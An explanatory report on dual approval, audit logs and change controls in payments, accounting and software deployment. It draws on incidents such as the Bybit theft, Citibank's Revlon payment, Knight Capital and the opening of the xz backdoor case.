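On 21 February 2025, thieves used valid approval signatures to take more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. A *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain, controlled the wallet holding the money and acted as the gate. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), three of the six authorised signers had signed the transaction that enabled the theft.

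The signers viewed transactions through a web page supplied by another company, Safe{Wallet}. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said that the team was making a routine transfer from offline storage, that the page displayed the correct address and transaction data, and that its web address was genuine. But *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers had altered what the signers saw. The transaction they signed changed the wallet's underlying program and gave the attackers control. Curvegrid reports that the attackers emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, or less than three minutes at Ethereum's usual pace.

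Bybit hired the security firm Sygnia to investigate. In interim findings quoted in DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*, Sygnia traced the likely cause to malicious code from Safe{Wallet}'s infrastructure and found no compromise of Bybit's own. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that the attackers seem to have entered through a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer.

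The digest-and-verify procedure worked correctly. The smart contract checked three signatures against the transaction it was about to carry out, and they matched. But the signers had judged a different transaction, the one the page showed them. Requiring a fourth or fifth signature, even from separate keys, would have added little protection if those signers had relied on the same page.

Bybit's signers had another possible source of information in their hardware wallets, small devices that hold private keys and have their own screens. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an expert named Fierman faults them for approving the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. His criticism is fair only to the extent that the device displayed details a person could interpret. A signer who sees only a digest can compare it with another digest but can't judge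 from it what the transaction will do.

The best defence is a signing device that generates a readable description from the exact data it is about to sign. For the supplier change, Daniel's device would display "Timber supplier: replace account ending 4471 with 9026", even if the web page showed something else. If the device can't do this, a second checker can open the unsigned change in different software on another computer and compare the digests. The gate can also apply stricter rules to rare and powerful changes. If Bybit's wallet had required a waiting period before its own program could be replaced, Bybit would have had time to notice.

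A misleading screen can cause large losses without any attacker, as Citibank found in 2020 when it mistakenly paid almost $900 million to Revlon's lenders.

### Who holds the key

A cryptographic signature made with Daniel's private key is evidence of his approval only if nobody else can use the key. If the key is an ordinary file on his laptop, a colleague or malware can copy it without his noticing. A hardware token is safer because it signs internally and never releases the key, but malware can still send a false request to a token that Daniel has left plugged in. Some tokens require him to press a button for each signature, but that helps only if he knows what he is signing.

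Some services keep the keys on their own servers and sign when a user logs in. These signatures still reveal later changes to the content, but they are no better than the service's login records as evidence of who approved it. A dishonest administrator at the service might be able to sign for anyone. Similarly, a script or AI agent with access to Daniel's key can sign as Daniel, whatever the firm decides about letting agents sign in their own names.

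The gate needs a list of which public key belongs to whom. An administrator who can put a new public key under Daniel's name can forge his approvals without stealing his private key, so changes to the list should also need a second person's approval. Part 11 requires a firm to verify a person's identity before issuing an electronic signature and forbids the firm from reassigning that signature to someone else.

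When Daniel loses his token, the firm has to cancel its key quickly. Part 11 requires a procedure for this when devices are lost or stolen, as well as strict controls on replacements. The gate should then refuse new signatures from the old key. A thief may backdate a signature, so the firm should accept older ones only if a time-stamping service or a protected log recorded them before the loss. The firm should not keep a spare copy of Daniel's signing key, since whoever holds the copy can sign as him. Giving him a new key doesn't affect his earlier approvals, which anyone can still verify with the old public key.

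### Logs that reveal tampering

Valid signatures don't show whether someone has deleted other records. If Daniel rejects a change and an administrator deletes the rejection, Moira's later approval looks like the only decision anyone made. The firm therefore needs a log of every submission, edit, approval and rejection, and a way to tell whether someone has altered it.

One method is a *hash chain*, in which each entry's digest also covers the digest of the entry before it. If H is the digest method and dₙ is the digest stored with entry n, then:

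dₙ = H(dₙ₋₁, entry n)

If the administrator deletes Daniel's rejection from position 57, the digest stored with the next entry no longer matches. The administrator can hide this by recalculating every digest from there to the end, which a computer can do quickly. To prevent that, the system should regularly send the latest digest and the number of entries to someone the administrator doesn't control, such as an outside auditor. The recalculated chain will not produce the digest the auditor holds. An administrator can still remove entries made since the last digest was sent, so how often the system sends digests limits how much can disappear unnoticed. The chain also cannot reveal a decision that the system never logged.

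Part 11 requires secure, computer-generated audit trails with the date and time of every entry that creates, modifies or deletes a record, and new entries must not obscure old ones. It does not require a hash chain. Under the more specific PIC/S draft, the system should also record who made each change, the old and new values, and the reason. No user should be able to edit the trail. Only an administrator with no part in manufacturing should be able to switch it off, and doing so must create an entry.

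The draft also expects someone not directly involved in the work to review the trail for signs such as repeated tests, omissions and unexplained changes. It recommends concentrating on the riskiest records because reading every entry may be ineffective. The review should happen before the firm releases the batch, unless the firm can justify the risk of finding an unwarranted change later.

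## Payments and accounts: from instruction to release

A large bank payment goes through much the same stages as Ruth's supplier change, but more people handle it and nobody can edit the result afterwards. In high-value payment systems such as Fedwire in the United States and CHAPS in Britain, a payment is normally final once it settles, so if the money has gone to the wrong place, the sender has to ask for it back.

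### The path of a large payment

Suppose the building firm buys a plot of land for £2.4 million. The amount is above the firm's online banking limit, so Moira sends the bank a signed letter with the account number of the seller's solicitor. Someone at the bank must first confirm that the letter is genuine. A guide for US bank examiners, *funds transfer operations (wire room)*, lists the usual methods: code words, calls back to the customer, and company resolutions that name the employees who may send payment orders.

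The payment then passes through several hands. Banks differ in the details, but a common arrangement looks like this:

| Step | Who does it | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Maker | The letter and an empty payment form | Every field, until they submit the form |
| Verification | Checker | The letter and the submitted payment | Nothing, but they can send it back |
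| Approval | Approver, usually someone more senior | A summary, the customer's balance and any warnings | Nothing, but they can reject it |
| Release | Software, sometimes after a last click by a member of staff | The approved payment, the balance and lists of people the bank may not pay | Whether the payment goes out, but not its contents |
| Reconciliation | Someone outside the payments team | The bank's own records and the payment system's statement | Nothing in the payment, but they can start an investigation |

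The checker can compare the form with the letter by eye, or she can retype the account number and amount without seeing the maker's entry and have the software compare the two versions. Retyping is slower, but it catches most typing slips because two people rarely make the same one. It can't catch a wrong account number in the letter.

The approver instead decides whether the bank should make this payment at all. He may ask why a small builder is suddenly sending £2.4 million, but he often works from a summary and may never open the letter. If the maker and checker have both misunderstood the instruction, their summary will contain the same mistake.

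Reconciliation usually happens the next morning, when a staff member compares the payments the bank meant to send with those in the payment system's report. Under the examiners' guide, banks should also check the sequence numbers on Fedwire messages, because a gap can reveal a missing record. Whoever does this work should have no part in making payments, since a thief who also reconciles the accounts can explain away the mismatch that would expose the theft.

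Many payments skip the first three steps. According to the guide, software in a bank's business department can generate a Fedwire message without anyone in the wire room typing it. People then have to check the program and the data it uses. A faulty program can repeat a mistake much faster than a clerk, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012.

### Journal entries and user permissions

An accountant changes a company's books by posting a *journal entry*, which records an amount in one account and a matching amount in another. Suppose the timber supplier delivers £60,000 of wood in March but won't send an invoice until April. Ruth prepares an entry that adds £60,000 to March's costs and £60,000 to what the firm owes. Moira checks it against the delivery notes and approves it, and the software posts it to the ledger. Later, someone compares the ledger with the supplier's statement.

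These steps resemble those of a payment, but no money leaves the firm, and a second entry can cancel the first. A false entry does harm by misleading people who rely on the accounts. Accounting software rejects an entry if its two sides don't match, but it can't tell whether Ruth chose the right accounts. If she records £60,000 of ordinary repairs as an improvement to the firm's building, the books still balance, but the month's profit is overstated by almost £60,000. To catch this, Moira needs to see the repair invoice and know how to classify it.

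A checker also needs to be free to refuse. At WorldCom, an American telephone company that went bankrupt in 2002, finance executives directed their staff to record billions of dollars of running costs as assets, and the accountants who might have objected worked for those executives.

A change to someone's permissions can do more damage than one false payment, because it may allow many. According to Citi's *Why Dual Approval Matters*, the bank requires dual approval for changes to user profiles and entitlements on its online service for businesses. It highly recommends dual approval for payments but does not require it. Customers can require up to nine levels of approval for their most sensitive transactions.

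A manager's request to change someone's access usually lists only the right to be added, but the approver should see every right the person would then hold. For example, if Daniel already approves payments, letting him reconcile the bank statement as well creates a risk. A test that compares the maker and checker of each payment wouldn't catch this combination, because reconciliation is a separate task.

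The equivalent of reconciliation is an access review, in which a manager periodically compares people's access rights with what their jobs require. A quarterly review will miss a right that someone added on Friday and removed on Monday, so the firm also needs a log of every change.

### What supervisors and company law require

Most of the official texts require separated duties and leave each bank or company to decide which transactions need two people.

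The Basel Committee (2026), through which central banks and supervisors agree international standards, issued a consolidated draft of its guidelines in February and invited comments until 26 June. The draft's chapter on electronic banking, *Digitalisation and financial technology risks* (2026), says that access controls should "support proper segregation of duties", but it doesn't call for a second person on every payment.

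The chapter is stricter about permissions. No person or system should be able to change its own access rights, and someone with adequate authority should approve any change. According to a footnote, the first rule may not be feasible for system administrators, so their accounts should be monitored with other stringent controls. Under the chapter's guidance, banks should also consider keeping clear audit trails whenever anyone grants, changes or withdraws access rights. The chapter also includes a warning that programming errors and fraud may be harder to detect early when payments run from start to finish without human handling.

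The Basel Committee's core standard on internal control, *Principle 26* (2024), is more general and requires supervisors to determine that banks have "adequate internal control frameworks".

The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article (2): Internal Control Framework* (2018) requires banks' internal controls to address the four-eyes principle, which it explains as "segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets, double signatures". It lists payments and reconciliation among the critical functions that banks must separate, but doesn't specify which documents need two signatures or require two people for each transaction.

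When a US bank loses its electronic connection to Fedwire and has to give its instructions by telephone, every transaction requires two people. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Fedwire® Offline Services as a Limited Contingency Tool* tells banks to have at least two authorised people available, because the same person "may not both originate and verify an offline transaction". For banks using the normal connection, the Fed offers extra controls on outgoing messages. The Federal Reserve Banks (2019) described one of these as "an optional but important complement" to a bank's own risk management.

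The Securities Exchange Act requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". A general authorization can be a standing rule that lets one clerk pay any invoice below $5,000, so the Act does not require a second person's approval. Companies must also compare their records with their actual assets at reasonable intervals.

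The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added a requirement that management assess and report on the company's controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. This encourages companies to use two-person approval, because the approvals leave a record that an auditor can test. But neither Act requires two-person approval for each payment or journal entry.

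### Three approvals at Citibank

On 11 August 2020, Citibank intended to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to Revlon, the cosmetics firm, but it also sent them almost $900 million of its own money. Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the resulting lawsuit, described what happened in his findings of fact in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021).

Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. Five lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of another Revlon loan, and Citibank had to pay them the interest they had earned so far. Its loan software, Flexcube, could not easily pay interest to those five alone, so Revlon agreed to pay interest to all the lenders.

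The easiest, and perhaps only, way to do this in Flexcube was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the *principal*, the roughly $894 million Revlon still owed apart from interest, to an internal "wash account" to keep it in the bank.

Flexcube sent payments out of the bank by default. According to Citibank's manual, staff had to enter an internal wash account in the FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL fields to keep the principal in the bank. The maker filled in only PRINCIPAL, so Flexcube sent the money out. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the omission should have stopped the payment.

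Citibank required three people to review the payment, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. The maker and checker worked in India for Wipro, an outside contractor, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. The maker entered the payment between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m., New York time. He then emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to the account Citibank used to pay lenders. The checker reviewed the entry, agreed, and sent the approver a similar note. The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

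When the checker took the final steps, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue. The warning didn't include the amount. He expected the interest to leave, so he clicked "yes".

All three men believed that filling in PRINCIPAL was enough, so they misread the effect of the maker's entries, which the screen showed correctly. The emails made the mistake harder to notice because each repeated the intended result as if it were a fact about the payment. As with Bybit's signers, a fourth approver with the same belief would have added little. The approvers needed a screen that displayed the effect in plain terms, such as "About $902 million will leave the bank."

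Citibank already had the information it needed to catch the error. At about 5:30 p.m., before the payments went out, it had sent the lenders notices of the interest they would receive. One notice gave the amount as $29,544.59, but that lender received $3,411,436.99. A program could have stopped the transfer by comparing the total of the outgoing payments with either the total on the notices or the money Revlon had supplied, which covered only the interest.

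At 6:53 p.m. the maker sent the checker screenshots that listed both the interest and the $894 million under "Amount Paid". The checker saw nothing wrong, because he thought the label meant that the principal had gone to the wash account.

The checker discovered the mistake the next morning during a routine comparison of the previous day's expected and actual payments. He emailed the approver at 9:37 a.m. The approver at first blamed the software, Flexcube, and warned his team that it was not working properly. He learned about the two empty fields later that day. Citibank began asking the lenders to return the principal at about 2:25 p.m., roughly 20 hours after sending it.

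Reconciliation therefore worked, although the person who did it had also checked and released the payment. He reported the problem promptly, but a dishonest employee in the same position could have concealed it.

### The fight to recover the money

According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it. Others held on to more than $500 million and refused to give it back, and Citibank sued the investment firms that managed their money.

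The firms relied on New York's *discharge for value* rule, which lets someone who receives money by mistake keep it if it pays a genuine debt, provided they did nothing to cause the mistake and had no notice of it. In February 2021, Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money. The payments matched what Revlon owed them to the penny, and he accepted that the managers had believed Revlon was repaying the loan early. He wrote that it would have been "borderline irrational" to suppose that such a sophisticated bank had made an unprecedented mistake of nearly $1 billion.

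The Second Circuit appeals court overturned his judgment in *Citibank v. Brigade* in September 2022. It held that the firms did have notice of the mistake, and that the lenders had no right to repayment yet because the loan was not due for another three years.

Loeb & Loeb's *Second Circuit Reverses Ruling*, a law firm's summary, lists the warning signs that the court relied on. Nobody had told the lenders to expect early repayment, though their contract entitled them to notice. Revlon was insolvent and was unlikely to have the money. Investors were trading the loan at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so Revlon could have bought it back for far less. Four days earlier, Revlon had made an offer to other creditors to avoid repaying the loan sooner. The court held that a prudent person would have asked about the payment, and that a call to Citibank would have revealed the error.

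After the 2021 ruling, banks that administer loans began adding clauses that require lenders to return mistaken payments. These clauses improve a bank's chances of recovering the money, but the bank still has to find the mistake and ask for the money back.

### $81 trillion on a back-up screen

In April 2024, Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The error became public in February 2025. The Financial Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (2025) traces it to four payments intended for a customer's account in Brazil. A screening system had stopped them in March as possible sanctions breaches. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its systems.

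Citi's technology staff told an employee to enter the payments by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the user had to delete, but the employee left them in.

*Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that two employees missed the error and a third caught it 90 minutes after the bank had posted the credit. Reversing the credit took several hours. Quartz reports that the third employee had noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and that the two who missed the error were both officials assigned to check the transaction. Lake does not give their roles. Two checks failed if Quartz is right, but only one did if one of the two was the employee who typed the amount.

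Someone who didn't understand complicated loans could still see that this amount was wrong. It was more than 1.5 times the value of all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A program could have rejected it with a simple upper limit. Two people missed the error, but the third employee could catch it without rereading the payment, because the false credit had disturbed balances that he or she was already watching.

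Citigroup told Lake that the mistake was an entry between two of its own ledger accounts, that its detective controls had found it promptly, and that other controls would have stopped any money leaving the bank. The claim is plausible because no bank could have sent $81 trillion, but that reasoning does not apply to a smaller error. Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before, according to an internal report seen by the Financial Times.

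Citi had another near miss that April. The Edge Singapore reports that someone in the bank's wealth-management business pasted an account number into the field for the dollar amount and almost moved about $6 billion to a customer's account. The bank found the error on the next business day. Here too, a program could have compared the amount with the account number and asked the user to confirm the amount.

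### Stolen credentials at Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and used stolen credentials to send false payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank had an account. They sent the orders over SWIFT, the network that banks use to exchange payment messages. The New York bank blocked most of them but carried out several, and about $81 million went to accounts in the Philippines.

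The network identified the sender as Bangladesh Bank, and the credentials were valid, but neither fact showed whether anyone at the bank had decided to make the payments. Dual approval stops a thief who has only one password. It helps much less if he controls the computers that both maker and checker use, because he can collect both passwords as they log in. Approving payments on an independent device, as Citi's note describes, makes the theft harder if the device has its own login and the thief has not broken into it too.

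The thieves also tampered with the bank's local records of the transfers, which delayed discovery. Staff could not reliably reconcile the accounts using records that the thieves could alter. A bank can protect itself by getting statements directly from the institution that holds its money, through a channel separate from its payment computers. It also needs someone to read them at weekends, when its office may be empty while banks in other countries are still making payments.

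### Weak controls and collusion

Figures on employee fraud come mainly from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators. Its latest survey, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The investigators surveyed named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness that contributed to the fraud in 33% of cases, the overriding of existing controls in 19%, and managers' failure to review the work in 18%.

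A separate category, a lack of independent checks or audits, accounted for only 4%. That figure may understate how often a checker was missing, because an investigator could have recorded a firm with no second approver under "lack of internal controls".

Almost half of the cases, 49%, involved more than one perpetrator, and losses rose with the number of people:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
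|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

The ACFE suggests that people who commit fraud together cause larger losses partly because they can get past controls more easily. The causation could also run the other way, since a large fraud may need more people to carry it out.

The figures also don't show how often a maker conspired with a checker. Among the frauds with accomplices, 48% involved other employees, who may have had no role in approvals. Another 29% involved suppliers and 11% customers. If a purchasing manager and a supplier agree on an inflated price and share the difference, the invoice is real and matches the order, so a maker and a checker who both do their jobs honestly can still let the payment through.

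Median losses also rose with authority, from $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees to $475,000 for those by owners and executives. Senior people control more money, and they may also be able to tell a checker what to approve. Among executives' frauds, 20% depended mainly on overriding a control, and another 20% on a "poor tone at the top", in the survey's words.

Respondents also reported which of 18 anti-fraud controls their organisations had. Neither separation of duties nor dual approval is on the list, so the survey provides no evidence on whether firms that use them lose less. One listed control, job rotation and compulsory holidays, temporarily puts a second person in charge of someone's work. Only 8% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had this control, compared with 32% of larger ones.

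Surprise audits were associated with 50% lower median losses. But firms that hold surprise audits probably differ in other ways from firms that don't, and the survey cannot separate the effect of the audits from those differences.

The way ACFE collected its cases also limits the conclusions. ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, which favours costly cases and perhaps those with several perpetrators. It accepted only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible. The data therefore exclude undiscovered frauds, as well as attempts that a checker stopped before anyone lost money, unless those attempts led to an investigation.

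There is also no comparison group of firms that avoided fraud. If a third of those firms also lacked internal controls, the 33% figure would not be evidence of whether controls prevent fraud. The investigators also judged each weakness after the fraud had come to light, when the missing control was easiest to see.

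## Software changes: from proposal to deployment

Developers can change the accounts program that stops Ruth from approving her own payments, and a mistake could weaken that control at every firm that uses the program. For example, the program currently checks each payment separately, so a clerk can avoid a second approval by splitting a £15,000 payment into two of £7,500. Suppose Priya, a developer at the company that makes the program, wants to close this loophole.

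### From branch to live system

The company keeps its code in a *repository*, which stores the files together with their earlier versions. The *main branch* holds the version that goes to customers. Priya starts a branch of her own, a separate line of work that leaves the main branch untouched, and changes one line:

```
- needed = approvals_for(payment.amount)
+ needed = approvals_for(payment.amount + paid_today(payment.supplier))
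```

This display of removed and added lines is called a *diff*. She saves the change as a commit and opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add her commits to the main branch. Opening it is equivalent to Ruth pressing "submit".

A test server then runs automated tests. One sends a payment of £7,500, enters another for the same amount, and checks that the second needs two approvals. The tests pass, but Priya's colleague Owen reads the diff and notices that `paid_today` counts only payments that have already gone out. A clerk could submit both payments at the same time, and each would need only one approval. No test covered this case. Priya adds a commit that also counts payments waiting for approval, the tests run again, and Owen approves the new version.

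The hosting platform, the website that stores the repository, now *merges* the change into the main branch. A build server turns the code into a runnable program, called the *build*. Finally, *deployment* installs that program in *production*, the live system that customers use.

| Step | Who or what acts | Is there usually a gate? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code on a branch | Priya | No, and it rarely needs one, because customers don't use the branch |
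| Opening a pull request | Priya | No, because it is only a proposal |
| Automated tests | Test server | Often: a failed test blocks the merge |
| Approval | Owen | Often: a missing approval blocks the merge |
| Merge | Hosting platform | Yes, if the team has told the platform to enforce the tests and approvals |
| Build | Build server | Often not, so whoever controls the server can add code that nobody reviewed |
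| Deployment | A script or a technician | It varies: many teams deploy automatically after a merge, or let one person do it |
| Changing a setting in production | An administrator | Often not, though a setting can change what the program does as much as new code can |

The approval check usually happens at the merge. According to Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements*, organisations commonly require all changes to important branches to go through pull requests, and often require successful tests and a minimum number of approvals. But customers run the software that is built and deployed after the merge, so the approval protects them only if those later steps faithfully deliver the code that Owen read.

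### Two-party review in SLSA

SLSA, the framework that supplied the term "two-party review", grades how carefully an organisation controls its code. Version 1.2 of SLSA's *Source* sets four levels. Level 1 requires a version control system such as Git. Level 2 adds a reliable history of who changed what, and Level 3 requires the platform to enforce the organisation's rules continuously. Level 4 requires two *trusted persons* to agree to every change to a protected branch before it merges.

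A trusted person is a human "authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes to the source". If Priya is trusted, her own agreement counts as one of the two required, so she needs only Owen's approval. If an outside volunteer proposes the same change, two trusted reviewers have to agree. An untrusted person may propose and review changes but not approve them.

Level 4 attaches three conditions to the approvals:

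- **The final revision must be the one approved.** If Owen had approved Priya's original line, his approval would not cover the commit she added later.
- **An approval holds only for its context**, such as one branch of one repository. If Owen approves the change for next year's version of the program, Priya needs a new review before adding it to this year's, where the same line may behave differently beside older code. SLSA makes room for well-understood automatic merges, such as creating a branch for a release.
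- **Reviewers must see the result clearly.** The platform must display changes to text as a readable diff. For images, compiled programs and other files that aren't plain text, it only *should* help people understand the change.

Reviews should cover at least the security of the code, but SLSA does not specify how thoroughly reviewers must read it. Level 4 is therefore stronger evidence that two authorised people agreed to a change than that the change is sound.

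The level also requires the review rule to stay on. If an administrator turns off review for an afternoon and someone merges a change, the organisation can then claim continuous review only from a later revision. The platform issues signed statements about each revision, so a customer can check the claim without relying on the company's own account.

An organisation may give a *trusted robot* a permanent exception, which can allow it to merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. SLSA defines a trusted robot as automation that the organisation authorises to act "in explicitly defined contexts". No single person must be able to influence its identity or its code. Otherwise, Priya could rewrite the robot to merge anything she liked. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, a GitHub tool that updates the outside libraries a program depends on, and programs that move code between repositories.

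The exception is safer for moving code than for updating libraries. A robot that copies reviewed code between repositories adds no new code, but one that installs the latest version of a library brings in code written by strangers. That code may contain an attack even if the robot works as intended. An AI agent cannot be either of the two trusted persons, because SLSA reserves that role for humans.

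### Branch protection on GitHub

GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, lets a team set *branch protection* rules for important branches. Many of the settings described in GitHub's *About protected branches* are optional, so two teams that both use branch protection may have very different controls.

A team can require a certain number of approvals from people with *write permission*, the right to change the repository. GitHub doesn't let Priya approve a pull request she opened. The team can also require approval from a *code owner*, a person or group responsible for particular files. Without this setting, a colleague who designs the program's icons could approve Priya's change to the payment rules.

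Another option dismisses stale approvals. When Owen approves, GitHub records the diff, and if the diff later changes, his approval no longer counts.

Dismissing stale approvals doesn't help if Owen adds a commit to Priya's branch and then approves the result. He didn't open the pull request, so GitHub accepts his approval, though nobody else has approved his code. To address this, a team can require the latest *push* (upload of commits) to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. GitHub offers this setting as a compromise for complicated pull requests, because earlier approvals can remain in place. It recommends dismissing stale approvals if the team fears that someone will slip new content into an approved request. A team can use both settings, but the push rule excludes only the person who made the latest push, whereas the pseudocode for Ruth's supplier change barred everyone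 who had ever edited it.

GitHub treats a required test as satisfied if its status is "successful", "neutral" or "skipped", so a test that never ran may not block a change. Unless the team accepts results only from a particular app, anyone with write permission can also set a test's status, so Priya could report that her own code had passed.

A rejection can also be overridden. If Owen requests changes and then goes on holiday, anyone with write permission can dismiss his objection, although the team can restrict that right.

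By default, these restrictions do not apply to administrators or to anyone else with permission to bypass branch protection. A separate setting extends the rules to them. Small teams often have good reason to leave this setting off, since an administrator may need to repair the live system at night. But if everyone on a team of four is an administrator, the default makes review voluntary. Even with the setting on, an administrator who can edit the rules can briefly switch them off, as in the accounts program, so someone should review the log of rule changes.

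The platform's own software can also have flaws. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes one that could let code reach a protected branch without an approved pull request, because GitHub combined approvals from different requests. The update also addressed the *merge base*, the most recent version the two branches share. A diff shows what has changed since the merge base, so moving the base can alter the proposed change even if nobody edits Priya's branch. When GitHub is set to dismiss stale approvals, it now requires a new approval if a different merge base introduces new changes.

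### Card payments and financial audits

Companies that handle card payments have to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS and currently at version 4.0.1. To prepare for a revision, the PCI Security Standards Council (2026) invited comments on the standard from 3 June to 20 July 2026 and asked whether particular requirements should change because of the effects of AI.

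PCI DSS requires a review of a company's own software before release, a rule reproduced in the PCI Security Standards Council's self-assessment questionnaire, *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Merchants* (2024). If the review is manual, the reviewer must be someone other than the author and must know about secure coding and review techniques. Management must also approve the change before release. A person with formal responsibility for releases can count as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code. Priya's change would therefore need three people: Priya, Owen and a release manager.

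The separate-reviewer rule, however, applies only to manual reviews, and the standard also accepts automated ones. A company that uses only a scanning program still needs "documented change approval by authorized parties", but that wording does not exclude the change's author. An assessor who wants to know whether two people were involved has to ask how the company reviews changes.

PCI DSS also lets companies meet many requirements in their own way if they achieve a stated objective. The objective for manual reviews, as reproduced in WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, is that nobody should be able to bypass the process and that it must be effective at finding security flaws. GitHub's default exemption for administrators would be hard to reconcile with that objective.

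PCI assessors test the change process by examining the written procedures, then taking recent changes to the company's systems and tracing each one back to its paperwork. The direction matters because an assessor who started with a list of approved pull requests could confirm every approval and still miss a file that someone had copied straight to the live server.

Auditors of financial reporting run similar tests, because they rely on the software that produces the accounts. If a program totals supplier invoices correctly in March and nobody can alter it without approval, an auditor has good reason to trust its totals in October. She typically asks for a list of every change that reached production during the year, preferably generated by the system, and selects a sample. For each sampled change, she looks for a request, test results and evidence that someone other than the developer approved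 it before deployment. She also checks whether any developer can put code into production alone.

An auditor who finds that all 25 changes in a sample were properly approved has some assurance about routine work, but the sample may easily miss a change that bypassed approval. She therefore has to test access rights as well as approvals. She also needs evidence that the list of changes she sampled from is complete, which she might get by comparing it with the dates on the files in production.

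### Knight Capital: the eighth server

On 1 August 2012, a faulty deployment cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million. The main public account is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to stock exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a running count of the shares bought or sold to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that count to another part of SMARS without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

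In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to begin on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg. It reused the *flag*, an on/off marker in each order, that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one server. No second technician reviewed the deployment, and Knight had no written procedure requiring this.

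When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in other stocks.

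Reviewing the new code before the merge would not have prevented this, since the seven servers that had the code worked properly. A second technician or a short script could have caught the problem by comparing the program's digest on all eight servers.

Knight had other chances to avoid or limit the loss. From 8:01 that morning, a system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The unwanted trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it.

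Staff tried to repair the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but this made matters worse because Power Peg began processing orders there too. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* reproduces the passage of the order that describes this.

John Allspaw, an engineer who runs the Kitchen Soap blog, objects to using the order to explain the accident. He argues that a regulator's task is to list the rules a firm broke, and that saying nobody reviewed the deployment describes something that didn't happen, without explaining why people acted as they did. He assumes that they did what made sense to them at the time, and wants to know whether a dashboard, an alert or something else made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code. He also doubts that a review guarantees safety, and points out that returning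 to the last working version, as Knight's staff tried to do, is an ordinary response to a bad deployment.

Allspaw is right that a missing review doesn't explain the accident, since plenty of deployments go well without one. But we can know that a check of all eight servers would have caught the mistake without knowing why the technician made it. The reason matters more in designing the check. If a misleading dashboard had fooled the technician, a second person would have needed a different source of information, just as Bybit's signers needed one.

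jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* calls the missing second technician "perhaps least egregious" of three failures. It considers leaving dead code in the program worse, and changing it in 2005 without a test worst of all. The post also dismisses the SEC's complaint about controls inside SMARS, arguing that a program needn't repeat checks that earlier programs have already made. This argument is weaker, because the earlier programs checked the orders going in, and only a check on the orders coming out could have revealed that SMARS was sending millions of them. A commenter on Allspaw's post similarly argued for an independent limit at the point where orders leave for the market.

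Such a limit would have worked whatever caused the flood, and faster than any human checker could. A similar automatic check could have stopped Citibank's Revlon payment.

### The xz backdoor: an attacker with approval rights

Unlike the Knight technician's honest mistake, the xz attack was deliberate, and it was carried out by someone the project had trusted with its code. *xz* is a set of free tools for compressing files, included in many versions of the Linux operating system. According to research!rsc's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan worked on it diligently for more than two years before installing a *backdoor*, a hidden way into other people's computers. The attacker could have run any command on affected machines without logging in.

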